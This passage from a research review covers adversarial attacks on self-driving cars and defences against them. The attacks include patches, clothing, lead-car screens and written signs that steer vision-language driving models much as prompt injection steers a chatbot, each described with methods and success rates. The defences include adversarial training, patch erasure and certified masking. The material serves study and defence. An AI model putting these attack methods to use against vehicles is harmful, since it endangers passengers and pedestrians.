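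Emergency braking prevented all of these accidents when it used an independent sensor, but only 19% when it used the same false distances as the rest of the system. A simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds prevented 40%. The 100% figure assumes that the independent sensor always reports the true distance, which real sensors do not, but the gap between 19% and 100% is too large for that assumption to explain fully.

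Emergency braking was much less useful against errors that changed the car's path. Even with independent data, it prevented only 41% of those accidents, mostly by stopping the car before it left the lane. Drivers prevented 78% with a reaction time of 1 second and 48% with 2.5 seconds.

### Do full systems absorb the errors?

One reading of these experiments is that most perception errors don't change how a complete driving system behaves, so success rates measured on a model alone greatly exaggerate the danger. The original stop-sign attacks, the steering patches and the lone pedestrian in the flower shirt all support this reading. Another reading is that the attacks failed because their designers targeted a detector and ignored the rest of the car. Shen and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that without system-level tests, apparent progress in both attack and defence could be meaningless.

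The redesigned stop-sign attacks are strong evidence for the second reading. Changing only the pattern, with the same tracker, planner and controller, raised the rate of violations from zero to about 70%. Sato and colleagues designed their road patch around the car's motion from the start, and it also caused a collision in every simulated run. A tracker can only smooth the camera's output over time, so it passes on an error that lasts long enough at the right distance.

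A better pattern would not have defeated the GPS rule in Wong and colleagues' test, because no printed pattern can change the route. The same applies to emergency braking that relies on its own sensor. The first reading therefore holds best for cars that check the camera against information the attacker can't alter, and only for the functions that check covers. In tests on production Teslas, cars followed false lane markings and accelerated after misreading a speed limit, which suggests that not every function had such a check.

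The redesigned attacks use white-box access to the detector, a large advantage that a real attacker might lack. No one appears to have shown that a pattern designed for a full pipeline still works when both the detector and the pipeline are unfamiliar to the attacker.

### What simulators leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation, and each simulation leaves out something different. The emergency-braking study never showed OpenPilot's camera a pattern, and its simulated drivers followed fixed rules. The stop-sign study used film of real printed signs, which makes its detection rates more believable, but it tested a pipeline assembled from research and open-source parts. Its authors say the effect on real driving systems remains unclear and propose testing commercial systems such as Tesla's next.

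The differences between simulation and real driving could make an attack either less or more dangerous than simulated tests suggest. Glare, dirt and camera noise would probably weaken a printed pattern, and a commercial car may have maps or sensors that the simulated one lacks. But a real car may also brake more gently than the simulated one, or miss an object for longer stretches.

Testing on real vehicles would answer some of these questions. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that links CARLA to physical cars, including the Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, and records when a human driver takes over. The short paper reports no attack results.

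### The record on public roads

There appears to be no public record of anyone maliciously using an adversarial pattern against a car in traffic, or of a crash that investigators traced to one. The nearest case is Jason Carr's stop-sign T-shirt, though Carr was only demonstrating a weakness. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) classes it as a hazard, meaning that it had caused no harm but plausibly could. According to Carscoops, Carr also emerged from behind parked cars in his first video, which gave the robotaxi another reason to stop.

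People have found simpler ways to interfere with driverless cars. Fortune (2023) reported that in July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel urged people to place traffic cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis to protest against their expansion. KQED describes a more threatening case, in which two men stood in front of a Waymo and demanded a passenger's phone number while the car waited. Like the stopping patches, this worked because the car was cautious.

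The lack of recorded attacks is some evidence that they are rare, but an attack could also be mistaken for an ordinary perception error. Investigators would need the camera footage or the object itself to tell the two apart, and a reason to suspect that someone had designed the object to cause the error.

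## Attacks on driving models that plan a path or read text

The attacks on lane, sign and pedestrian detection each corrupt one output, such as a lane curve or a bounding box, that the rest of the software uses. An end-to-end network plans a path directly from the camera images and may have no such output. A vision-language model processes images and text together, and can describe the scene in words and choose an action such as "brake". A vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs the car's movements directly, and may also produce a description in words along the way.

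### Cars that use these designs

According to 42HOW's *End-to-End*, Tesla released version 12 of FSD to ordinary customers in late January 2024, and its network replaced more than 300,000 lines of city-driving code. In October 2025, Tesla vice president Ashok Elluswamy presented the end-to-end model behind both FSD and the company's robotaxis in a talk listed as *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025).

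The Chinese carmaker XPENG launched its VLA system, VLA 2.0, in March 2026, according to its announcement *AI Transforms the World* (2026). Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) dates the full rollout to 22 September. XPENG has since presented a way to run the system on Orin-X chips, according to Sia's *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI* (2026). On production cars it is a Level 2 system, according to MotorBox's *Ho provato Xpeng P7 con VLA 2.0 in Cina*.

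Results on older lane detectors may not apply to cars driven by end-to-end networks. The road patch and the Tesla stickers worked by corrupting detected lane lines, which an end-to-end network need not calculate. But the design may make some attacks easier, because if one network outputs both steering and speed, someone with white-box access can calculate how each pixel affects both.

### Signs that a model reads as commands

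Models that can read can be misled by text in a scene, a weakness that lane detectors lack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes an early experiment in which a handwritten label on an object made CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identify the object as whatever was written on the label. It also cites a test of 99 vision-language models, in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

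In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used written signs to change which action a model chose, rather than how it labeled an object. The attack resembles prompt injection in chatbots, where text from an outsider overrides the chatbot's instructions. UC Santa Cruz (2026), where most of the team worked, describes such attacks as purely digital until then. A written command could in principle call for any action the model can choose, whereas tape on a speed-limit sign changes one number.

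The words alone were not always enough. In one example, the model still chose to stop for pedestrians when a sign told it to go, but the same words in different colours changed its answer. The researchers therefore optimised each sign in two stages:

1. A separate language model proposed short phrases. The program added each phrase to a set of images, checked whether the target model chose the attacker's action, and used the results to guide the next proposals.
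2. A search algorithm tried combinations of these phrases and the sign's colours, and gradually concentrated on those that worked in the most images.

Choosing the phrase and optimising its colours both raised the attack's success rate in the driving test. The full method made GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, tell the car to proceed 84% of the time. The rate fell to 66% when the phrases were in plain colours, and to 58% when a randomly chosen phrase was in optimised colours.

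The driving test used questions from DriveLM, a research system that asks a model about the road scene before it chooses an action. The researchers put these questions, with images from nuScenes, to GPT-4o and the openly available model InternVL. They had not trained either model for driving. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's chosen action, such as turning left while pedestrians were crossing. The success rate on the images used to design the signs was 81.8% for GPT-4o and 54.7% for InternVL.

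The team also tested a small robot car whose path another robot blocked, so that the correct answer was to stop. They printed the signs, photographed the scene with the robot's camera and gave the photographs to the models. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's action on new street images and in the robot test:

| Test | Model | Without a sign | With an attack sign |
|---|---|---|---|
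| New street images | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| New street images | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car | GPT-4o | 4% | 88–93% |
| Robot car | InternVL | 17% | 42–54% |

InternVL often chose the attacker's action even without the sign, so on street images the sign added only 18 percentage points. In the robot test, the researchers removed the whole object for comparison and didn't test a blank or harmless sign. But GPT-4o's explanations referred to the words, so the text probably caused most of the effect on that model.

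The 81.8% that Burbano and colleagues reported is a share of answers about still images, and does not show how often a car would have acted on those answers. They did not test a production car, or any car in a full driving simulation. In their only full simulation, a drone landed on the unsafe one of two roofs in 92% of runs.

The attack may not work the same way on the VLA cars now on sale. XPENG's VLA 2.0 omits the step that translates the scene into language, according to techAU's *XPENG’s first mass-produced Level 4 Robotaxi rolls off the production line*, so it may have no written command for a sign to replace. But the network still has to respond to road signs, and there appears to be no public test of how other text affects its path.

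### Leading a car along the attacker's route

In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to divert a car to a destination chosen by the attacker while the car otherwise drove normally. A passenger in an unfamiliar city might not notice. Their system, JackZebra, uses a second car that drives ahead of the target with a screen on its back. The screen shows patterns that make the target's network plan a path left, right or straight ahead.

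The target keeps steering back toward its own route, so a single pattern would not be enough. The lead car tracks the target with a rear camera and changes the pattern when the target strays from the attacker's route. In one simulated run, the target was supposed to turn left at an intersection. When it began to drift left, the screen switched to a pattern meant to steer it slightly right, and the car went straight.

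The patterns also have to work against changing backgrounds. Instead of optimising for the average view, Sun and colleagues looked for the pattern that achieves

min over patterns of [max over surroundings of *L*],

where *L* is low when the network plans the attacker's path. One part of the program alters the background and the navigation signals, within limits, to make the attack fail. The other part then adjusts the pattern to work under those conditions.

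The researchers tested two agents in CARLA: SimLingo, which includes a language model, and TCP, which does not. An attack succeeded if the car came within 6 metres of the attacker's destination in 10 minutes. Both agents ended up there on 34 of 39 routes:

| Intersections on the route | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

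Some attacks failed for reasons unrelated to the agents' resistance, such as simulator crashes. The team repeated one route in 14 combinations of weather and light, and the attack failed to take the car all the way in three of them. Heavy rain blurred the pattern in two of those cases, and a reflection changed its colours in the third.

These results don't show how much of the effect came from the patterns. After the pattern changed, the steering moved in the intended direction 73% of the time for SimLingo and 78% for TCP, but chance alone might give about half. An agent trained on ordinary traffic may also tend to follow the car in front. Runs in which the lead car drove the same route with a blank screen would have shown how often that happened, but the researchers report none.

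The result for TCP also seems to conflict with Wong and colleagues' finding that steering patches failed on it because its controller overrode paths that strayed from the GPS route. Sun and colleagues do not say whether their version of TCP kept that rule. A screen that stays in view and responds to the car's movements is also a stronger attack than one fixed pattern.

The physical test used a small DonkeyCar indoors, with a phone as the lead car's screen. The driving agent, TCP, ran on a server and received the camera images over Wi-Fi. Without a pattern, the steering angle averaged 1.4 degrees to the right. It averaged 20.5 degrees to the left with the "left" pattern and 13.1 degrees to the right with the "right" pattern. In a second room, it averaged 10 degrees to the right with the "right" pattern. This is good evidence that a pattern on a real screen can affect TCP's steering, but the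 team did not try to lead the small car to a destination.

To test whether the patterns work across models, the researchers designed them on one version of TCP and used them against two variants of another version, on four routes. One variant followed the attacker's route to the end every time. The other completed two routes and covered 89% and 79% of the remaining two. All these models use the same type of image-processing network, so the test doesn't show that the patterns would work on a different company's car.

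### Attacking steering and speed together

A wrong turn that a driver might correct at low speed would be dangerous at a higher speed. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024) designed a single faint pattern to make a network both steer right and speed up. They added the pattern to every frame of a recorded driving video. It changed each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels in simulated videos and 5 in real ones.

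Their program minimises the sum, over all the frames, of

*a* · exp(−*s*/2) + *b* · exp(−*v*/2),

leaving out a constant factor. Here *s* and *v* are the changes in the network's steering and speed outputs in the attacker's direction, and *a* and *b* are weights that add up to 1. Each term shrinks as the corresponding change grows, so the search concentrates on frames in which the attack is not yet working.

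With fixed weights, the easier of the two aims can dominate the search. UniAda compares how quickly the two terms are falling and gives more weight to the one that lags behind. In one video, the speed error grew first, so the program shifted weight to steering until that error grew too. These are the average errors:

| Network and videos | Equal weights | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| CILRS, simulated | 22.2° and 21.9 km/h | 29.2° and 22.3 km/h |
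| CILR, simulated | 22.6° and 17.4 km/h | 25.6° and 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer, real | 3.1° and 1.1 km/h | 3.5° and 11.0 km/h |

Attacking steering and speed together did not weaken the effect on either. On the driving model CILRS, a pattern designed only for steering caused an average steering error of 23.7 degrees, and one designed only for speed caused an average speed error of 19.5 km/h.

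The combination matters because sideways acceleration in a bend rises with the square of the speed. If a car travelling at 50 km/h sped up by 22 km/h, the same turn would require

(72 ÷ 50)² ≈ 2.1

times as much grip from the tyres. It would also leave the driver less time to react.

UniAda is not a physical attack, because its pattern covers the whole image. A printed object could not reproduce it, so an attacker would need access to the camera data. The videos were recordings, so a wrong steering command never changed the next frame. The pattern also transferred poorly from CILRS to CILR, although the two networks have nearly the same design. The experiment does provide evidence that one pattern can serve two aims, which someone designing a physical patch for an end-to-end network could also try.

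### Compared with stickers and clothing

The new attacks differ from the older ones in what the attacker needs and what a passer-by would see:

| Attack | What the attacker used | What people would see | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road stickers on the Tesla | The same model of car, without gradients | Small marks on the road | Production car on a road |
| Patterned clothing | Usually the gradients of a public detector | Bold or camouflage-like clothes | Film of people, run through a detector |
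| Written signs, Burbano and colleagues | The model's answers and the instructions its developer gave it | A readable sign | Photographs from a small robot car |
| Lead car, Sun and colleagues | The agent's weights, or those of a similar agent | A car with a screen on its back | Full routes in simulation, steering of a small car |
| Faint pattern, Zhang, Keung and colleagues | The network's gradients and its camera images | Nothing | Recorded video |

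Written signs require the least technical knowledge of the model because the attacker needs only its answers, though these are harder to get from a car than from an online service. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) also designed ordinary patches without gradients, for vision-language driving systems in CARLA.

A readable sign is also the easiest for a person to understand, so a supervising driver or a bystander may realise that something is wrong. But the signs also worked in Chinese and Spanish, and a driver who doesn't know the language might miss the meaning. A screen on the back of a car looks less suspicious because some vehicles already carry advertising there.

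### Whether reasoning about the scene helps

A model that works through a scene step by step might be harder to mislead with a meaningless pattern. Burbano and colleagues tried an ordinary adversarial patch on LLaVA, a vision-language model, in the drone-landing task. A patch that filled 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one that filled 64% succeeded 40% of the time. They credit the model's step-by-step reasoning for part of this resistance but did not test the same model without it. The results for SimLingo suggest that using a language model does not by itself protect a driving system, since JackZebra's patterns diverted SimLingo as often as they diverted TCP.

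Written signs worked even when the model's reasoning was partly right. In the robot test, GPT-4o mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then recommended moving forward because the sign suggested this was safe. A better object detector would not have helped, because GPT-4o had already identified the obstacle. *QuISE* (2026) distinguishes text that a model treats as evidence about a scene from text it treats as an instruction, and GPT-4o's explanation has elements of both.

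More capable models could be easier or harder to mislead this way. The signs worked better on GPT-4o than on InternVL, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o being better at recognizing text. But a stronger model might also be better at judging whether a sign has authority over traffic. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the study tested neither its successors nor models trained specifically for driving. Burbano and colleagues point out that cars cannot ignore all text, because they have to read signs.

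Carmakers are adding more reasoning to their driving models, though not always in words. XPENG's X-Mind, which Monika (2026) describes in *XPENG unveils X-Mind framework*, uses a "visual chain of thought" before it makes a driving decision. This might make it less vulnerable to written commands, but attackers could target the visual steps instead. *ReasonBreak* (2026) already looks for weaknesses in Alpamayo, an Nvidia driving model that reasons before it acts.

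*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason longer than necessary. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in half a second, so a delay of that length could matter even if the model then chose the right action.

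## Defences inside the perception model

A defence inside the perception model is meant to stop a pattern from changing the model's output, so that no error reaches the tracker or planner. Developers can train the model on examples of attacks, alter every image before the model processes it, erase suspicious areas, or mask the image in a way that provably limits a patch's effect. These methods target patches and patterned clothing, and offer little protection against written signs, which mislead a model through their meaning.

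### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

A defence tends to look best against patterns designed before it existed. An attacker can buy a car and study its defences as well as its detector, so a fair test needs an adaptive attack, one designed to beat the defence.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests Feature Norm Clipping, which caps the unusually strong signals that patches tend to produce inside a network. On photographs of people with patches pasted on, Faster R-CNN's average precision was 37.3 without the defence and above 53 with it, even against a patch designed to beat it. The team then made the sides of the patches 50% longer. The defended detector still scored over 60 against large patches designed for the undefended detector, but it did no better than an undefended detector against large patches designed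 to beat the defence.

The team also printed a shirt and trousers with a pattern designed against three detectors: an undefended one, one with Feature Norm Clipping and one with adversarial training. They filmed two actors turning round 4 metres from the camera and ran the footage through nine defended versions of Faster R-CNN. The clothes succeeded in 65 to 98% of frames against the defended versions and 96% against the undefended one. Seven of the nine defences were not used to design the pattern, so an attacker may not need to know which defence a car uses. However, the test counted badly drawn boxes as misses, which can inflate the success rate.

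### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it is learning. It looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[max over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)].

Here *x* is a training image, *y* the correct boxes, and δ a pattern limited in area and strength. *L* is the detector's error, and E is the average over the training images. The inner search works like an attacker's design loop and finds the pattern that most increases the current model's error. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and the two steps alternate. The result is an ordinary detector that takes no longer to run.

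*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts adversarial training to object detectors. During training, it places a patch at a random position inside about half of the bounding boxes in each image. It divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, since changes there affect the detector most. It also adds faint noise to the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. It reuses calculations from one step to the next, so training needs close to the normal amount of computation.

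The table gives the average precision of Faster R-CNN in digital tests. The researchers designed the attacks against each trained model, using the patch of Thys and colleagues and the repeating texture and camouflage of the two Hu teams.

| Training | No attack | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches only | Not given | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
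| Faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| *PBCAT* | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone gave almost no protection against clothing. A network trained only on small patches can learn to rely on the parts of a person that the patch leaves uncovered, and a patterned outfit leaves very few. Larger training patches did not solve the problem. In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch's side length lowered the score against the repeating texture from 50.8 to 24.6. Li and colleagues suspect that such large patches destroy too much of the object for the network to learn from. Adding faint noise may have helped so much because it covers everything but leaves the object recognisable.

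Protection can also differ between two patterns that cover the same clothes. When the team trained DN-DETR, which has a different design, the detector scored 56.8 against the camouflage but only 16.8 against the repeating texture.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary images was small in this study, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured a larger one in *AdROD*. After they trained a YOLO detector on stop signs with patches, its average precision on a standard collection of everyday objects fell from 56.2 to 53.9.

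How well a defence works against real clothes depends heavily on what the attacker knew about the detector. In tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, clothes designed for the undefended detector fooled it in 96% of frames, but fooled a detector trained on faint noise in only 5%. Clothes designed against the trained detector fooled it in 77%. *PBCAT* has so far been physically tested only on older clothes that were not designed against it, and it detected people in most frames of four videos.

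### Compression, blurring and noise

An input transformation slightly changes every camera image to try to destroy the attack pattern while preserving the scene. Sato and colleagues tested five transformations against their road patches: JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels, random noise, a blur that replaces each pixel with the median value in its neighbourhood, and an autoencoder (a network that redraws the image from a compressed summary). They varied the strength of each method and ran their road scenarios with and without the attack.

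At every filter setting that left normal driving intact, the attack still succeeded 99 to 100% of the time. Stronger settings weakened the attack but also made the car leave its lane when there was no attack. The patches were apparently the original ones, so an attacker who designed them with the filters in mind might have done better.

Blur and compression stopped many of Kurakin and colleagues' digital patterns from working. But a pattern meant for the road has to work after being printed and filmed, so its designer has already allowed for most of the distortion a mild filter would add.

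Local Gradient Smoothing dims only areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. In the tests by Wu, Guo and colleagues, it took 1.1 times as long as the detector alone, but it lowered average precision on ordinary images from 56.2 to 47.2. Compression lowered precision only to 53.7 but took 6.7 times as long. An attacker can get past the smoothing filter by designing a smooth pattern.

### Finding and erasing the patch

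Other defences try to erase only the patch. Segment and Complete, a method from 2022, works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network marks the pixels that it thinks belong to a patch.
2. A second program fills in gaps in the marked area to make a complete shape.
3. The software removes everything inside that shape.
4. The detector runs on what is left of the image.

The defence barely lowers accuracy on ordinary images, from 56.2 to 55.8 in the same comparison, but it takes 5.6 times as long as running the detector alone. It also depends entirely on the first step, because the later steps cannot remove a patch the network has missed.

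Natural-looking clothing is a hard case for that network. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tested defences on film of actors wearing the repeating texture or the camouflage, with 192 frames of each. The makers had designed both outfits against an undefended Faster R-CNN. These are the average precision scores:

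| Defence | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 5.9 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 0.4 | 98.8 |
| Segment and Complete | 60.8 | 5.9 |
| Adversarial training on faint noise | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Segment and Complete helped considerably with the garish texture. With the camouflage, the score was the same as with no defence, probably because the network found nothing to erase. The smoothing filter helped with the camouflage but not the garish texture, so a good result on one garment is weak evidence that a defence will work on another.

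A segmentation network learns to recognise patches from examples, and camouflage looks more like ordinary clothing than like those examples. A patterned outfit also has no border with plain cloth for the network to detect. Even if the network found the whole pattern, erasing it would remove most of the person.

Small patches that imitate natural pictures cause similar trouble. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences, most of them on a set of 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. Against one natural-looking type, average precision was 73.5 with or without the Segment and Complete defence. But such patches are also weak attacks, since undefended detectors scored twice as high against this type as against a more conspicuous one. Full-body camouflage, by contrast, reduced an undefended detector's score almost to zero.

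Zheng and colleagues concluded that natural patches evade defences because they look unlike the patches the defences were trained on. Researchers had thought the reason was that natural patches contain less fine detail, but the team found little difference in fine detail. When they retrained Segment and Complete on their wider collection of patches, its score against a type of patch missing from that collection rose from 4 to 71, but the test did not use patches designed to attack the retrained network.

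Across all the patches, detectors scored an average of 30.7 with no defence, 60.9 with Segment and Complete, and 76.5 with NutNet, the best method. NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that do not fit with ordinary images. Most defences that worked on image files also worked on photographs of 30 types of printed patch, taken from 3 to 9 metres away.

One exception was PAD, which relies on a large general-purpose segmentation model. It scored 76.1 on the files, but in the photographs it tended to mistake people for patches, and it needs about 30 seconds per image. PAD held up well against adaptive attacks, whereas Segment and Complete failed easily. The researchers attribute PAD's resistance to the difficulty of calculating gradients through such a complex model. An attacker who could estimate them better might still succeed.

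### Combining erasure with training

Zhang, Chang and colleagues combined erasure with adversarial training so that each would compensate for the other's weakness. Their program converts the image to greyscale and measures the contrast within blocks of four pixels, then repeats this on coarser versions of the image. It blurs any area where the contrast exceeds a threshold. It then runs the detector on several copies of the image, each treated for a different range of detail, and merges the detection boxes.

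Suppose black is 0, white is 1, and a fine chequerboard has squares of 0.2 and 0.8. In a block of four, the program's measure is half the difference between the sums of the two diagonals:

(0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.6.

That is well above the threshold of 0.17, so the program blurs the pattern. With squares of 0.45 and 0.55, the measure is 0.1, and the program does not blur the pattern. But such low-contrast patterns resemble the faint noise that an adversarially trained detector has learned to resist.

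In digital tests against attacks designed to beat it, the combination had an average precision of 88.0 for a patch, 70.1 for the repeating texture and 54.6 for the camouflage. Without adversarial training, the same program scored 58.8, 15.9 and 4.7. The combination also scored 100 on both filmed outfits, but neither outfit was designed to beat it. Processing an image on a desktop graphics card took 56.8 milliseconds, up from 22.5.

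These results are close to those of *PBCAT* and somewhat better against the patch and the texture. Both defences come from a group at Tsinghua University that also helped design the texture and the camouflage. Tests by other groups, with other clothes, would be stronger evidence.

### A proof for small patches

A certified defence does not depend on predicting the attacker's pattern. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes one for image classifiers. The standard version assumes one square patch, of any design and in any position, up to a known maximum size.

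The method needs a set of masks, at least one of which will cover the patch wherever it is. According to *PatchCURE* (2023), which builds on the method, each mask must be at least as wide as

patch width + distance between the starts of neighbouring masks − 1.

Take a strip 13 pixels wide and a patch 2 pixels wide. If the masks start 3 pixels apart, each must be 4 pixels wide. Mask A then covers pixels 1 to 4, B covers 4 to 7, C covers 7 to 10, and D covers 10 to 13. Suppose the strip shows a stop sign and the patch is on pixels 5 and 6, so that only B hides it. The classifier might respond as follows:

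| First mask | Label | Labels after adding A, B, C or D as a second mask | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Speed limit | Not checked | Most common label |
| B | Stop | Stop, stop, stop, stop | Accept "stop" |
| C | Yield | Yield, stop, yield, yield | Reject "yield" |
| D | Speed limit | Not checked | Most common label |

If all the labels had agreed in the first round, the software would have output that label. Since they disagree, it checks each label that differs from the most common one by adding a second mask. The label from mask B stays the same under every second mask because B already hides the patch, so the software outputs it. The label from mask C changes when the software adds mask B. If every label it checked had changed, the software would have output the most common one.

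The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The mask that hides the patch then gives the right label, which passes the second round. A wrong label fails that round because adding the mask that hides the patch restores the right label. If the right label is already the most common, every other label fails the second round and the defence returns the right label. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

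On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *PatchCleanser* labelled 83.9% of ordinary images correctly. For 62.1% of images, it guaranteed a correct label against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Developers also train the classifier on images with blanked-out areas so that the masks confuse it less, as *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to images with several labels, still treats *PatchCleanser* as the best method for images with a single label.

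The 62.1% is a share of test images whose correct labels the researchers already knew. A car cannot check whether its camera image is one of the guaranteed ones. Masking also takes time. With 36 masks, for example, an ordinary image needs 36 runs of the classifier, and each label that needs checking can add 36 more.

### Why detectors and clothing are harder

Robustness is harder to prove for a detector because it outputs a set of boxes. A mask can hide a real object or cut it in half, and merging boxes from many masked images can add false ones. DetectorGuard, from 2021, raises an alarm when a separate robust model finds an object that the detector missed, but doesn't correct the boxes. The car would still have to decide whether to brake, and an attacker might set off the alarm on purpose.

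ObjectSeeker (2023) is designed to detect objects hidden by an adversarial patch. It runs the detector on many copies of the image with different parts blanked out, keeps boxes that appear only in some copies, and filters out duplicates. It certifies objects individually, guaranteeing that no patch within the stated limits can stop the system from reporting a certified object.

Zheng and colleagues found that, against one kind of patch, average precision on YOLOv3 rose from 32.2 without a defence to 68.5 with DetectorGuard and 69.2 with ObjectSeeker. NutNet, which offers no guarantee, reached 87.4. These scores measure performance against a particular attack, whereas a certified rate is the minimum performance against any patch up to a given size.

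ObjectSeeker barely reduces accuracy on ordinary images, but Wu, Guo and colleagues found that it took 96.6 times as long as the detector alone. On their small vehicle computer, the detector alone processed 66.9 images a second. At that rate, ObjectSeeker would take about 1.4 seconds per image, and a car at 30 miles an hour would travel 19 metres before the next result. With more than one patch in the scene, the number of combinations to check grows very quickly.

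A patterned shirt causes a different problem, because masks large enough to hide it also hide much of the person the model has to recognise. This can happen even when the shirt seems small enough for the guarantee. With a widescreen camera that covers 60 degrees, a shirt front 40 by 60 centimetres fills less than 2% of the image from beyond about 4 metres. But a square mask that hides the shirt must be at least 60 centimetres high, and double masking requires the right answer under every pair of masks. Two such masks can cover 1.2 metres of a person 1.7 metres tall, leaving little more than a head and shins. Trousers in the same pattern would require even larger masks.

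### Adjusting the threshold and changing the detector

A simpler way to recover hidden objects is to lower the detector's confidence threshold, but lowering it everywhere produces more false detections. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* proposes a threshold that varies across the image, based on how confident the detector usually is about people in each area. With Faster R-CNN, this raised the detection rate from 93% to 96% and the false-positive rate from 19% to 22%. The tests used ordinary pedestrians and fixed cameras. A moving car has no fixed scene to map, and a strong pattern can push a person's score far below any useful threshold.

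*AdROD*, a defence built for driving, keeps changing the detector so that an attacker cannot know which version to target. A small network turns random numbers into slight changes to the detector's weights. The same numbers determine how pixels are shuffled within small blocks of the image, and each version of the detector learns during training to read images shuffled in its own way. The system can run ten versions on one frame. If they disagree strongly about an object, the system treats this as a sign of an attack and keeps the object's bounding box even if its confidence score is low.

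Wu, Guo and colleagues tested the parts separately on stop signs, using the 2023 attack redesigned for a full driving pipeline. The undefended detector missed, mislabelled or misplaced the sign in 72.8% of frames. Changing only the weights reduced the failure rate to 61.3%, training with shuffled images to 49.8%, and doing both to 19.5%. Shuffling the pixels without retraining raised the rate to 83.4%, because the detector could no longer read the images properly.

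At first, the combined version accepted every box that any of the ten detectors reported, which lowered average precision on ordinary images from 56.2 to 42.4. Using disagreement to filter the boxes raised it to 54.1. With all ten detectors running continuously, the system could process only 5.4 frames a second, so the researchers built a mode that starts the extra detectors only when a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for more than three frames. This mode adds almost no delay in normal driving.

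In an outdoor test with physical patches, the on-demand mode reduced the attack success rate to 5.8% and averaged 13.9 frames a second under attack. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour moves about a metre between frames. Activating the extra detectors after only one missing frame lowered the success rate to 3.3%, but almost every brief miss then activated them.

The on-demand mode can help only after the ordinary detector has found the object at least once. That suits stop signs, which the undefended detector usually found from a distance before the patches took effect. But the ordinary detector may never find a pedestrian in patterned clothing who steps out from behind a van.

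## Defences in the rest of the vehicle, and what the rules require

A camera's detector may miss a pedestrian in patterned clothing, but the pedestrian's body still reflects laser light and radio waves and gives off heat. A car with sensors for these signals can brake for someone its camera has missed. The planning and control software can also limit the effect of an attack by rejecting an implausible lane or slowing down when the camera's output becomes unreliable. Researchers have found ways to attack all of these extra sensors, although most of the attacks take more effort than putting a sticker on a road.

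### What each extra sensor adds

Lidar times laser pulses as they return from nearby surfaces and builds a point cloud that records shape and distance. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, point out that stickers and paint change an object's colours but not its shape, so they barely affect the point cloud. Lidar can therefore detect a person whatever is printed on their shirt. It can also rule out some false obstacles. Gupta and Passerone describe a printed poster on the road that makes camera-based detectors detect an obstacle, where lidar would measure a flat surface.

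Lidar is much less useful for checking lane lines, because a painted line barely rises above the road. The software has to recognise the line by how strongly it reflects, and a sticker may reflect strongly too.

Radar measures distance and relative speed, even in darkness and fog, but it does not detect paint. A thermal camera records heat, so a person usually stands out at night, when ordinary cameras perform worst. A stereo camera compares two views to calculate distance. It can show that something solid is in the way even if the software doesn't recognise it as a person. None of these sensors can reliably tell a false lane line from a real one.

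The benefit also depends on how the car combines its sensors. Suppose a pattern hides a person from the camera 90% of the time, and the lidar software independently misses 5% of people. If the car brakes when either sensor detects someone, it fails to brake in

0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%

of cases. If it waits for both sensors to agree, it fails in

1 − (0.10 × 0.95) = 90.5%.

Braking on either signal has a cost, because a phantom in one sensor is then enough to stop the car.

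*What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) used driving simulators and recorded data to study attackers who control a single sensor. Attacks on the camera alone had limited effect on cars with several sensors, so the study targeted the lidar, which it treats as the part that most needs protecting.

### Objects that hide from camera and lidar together

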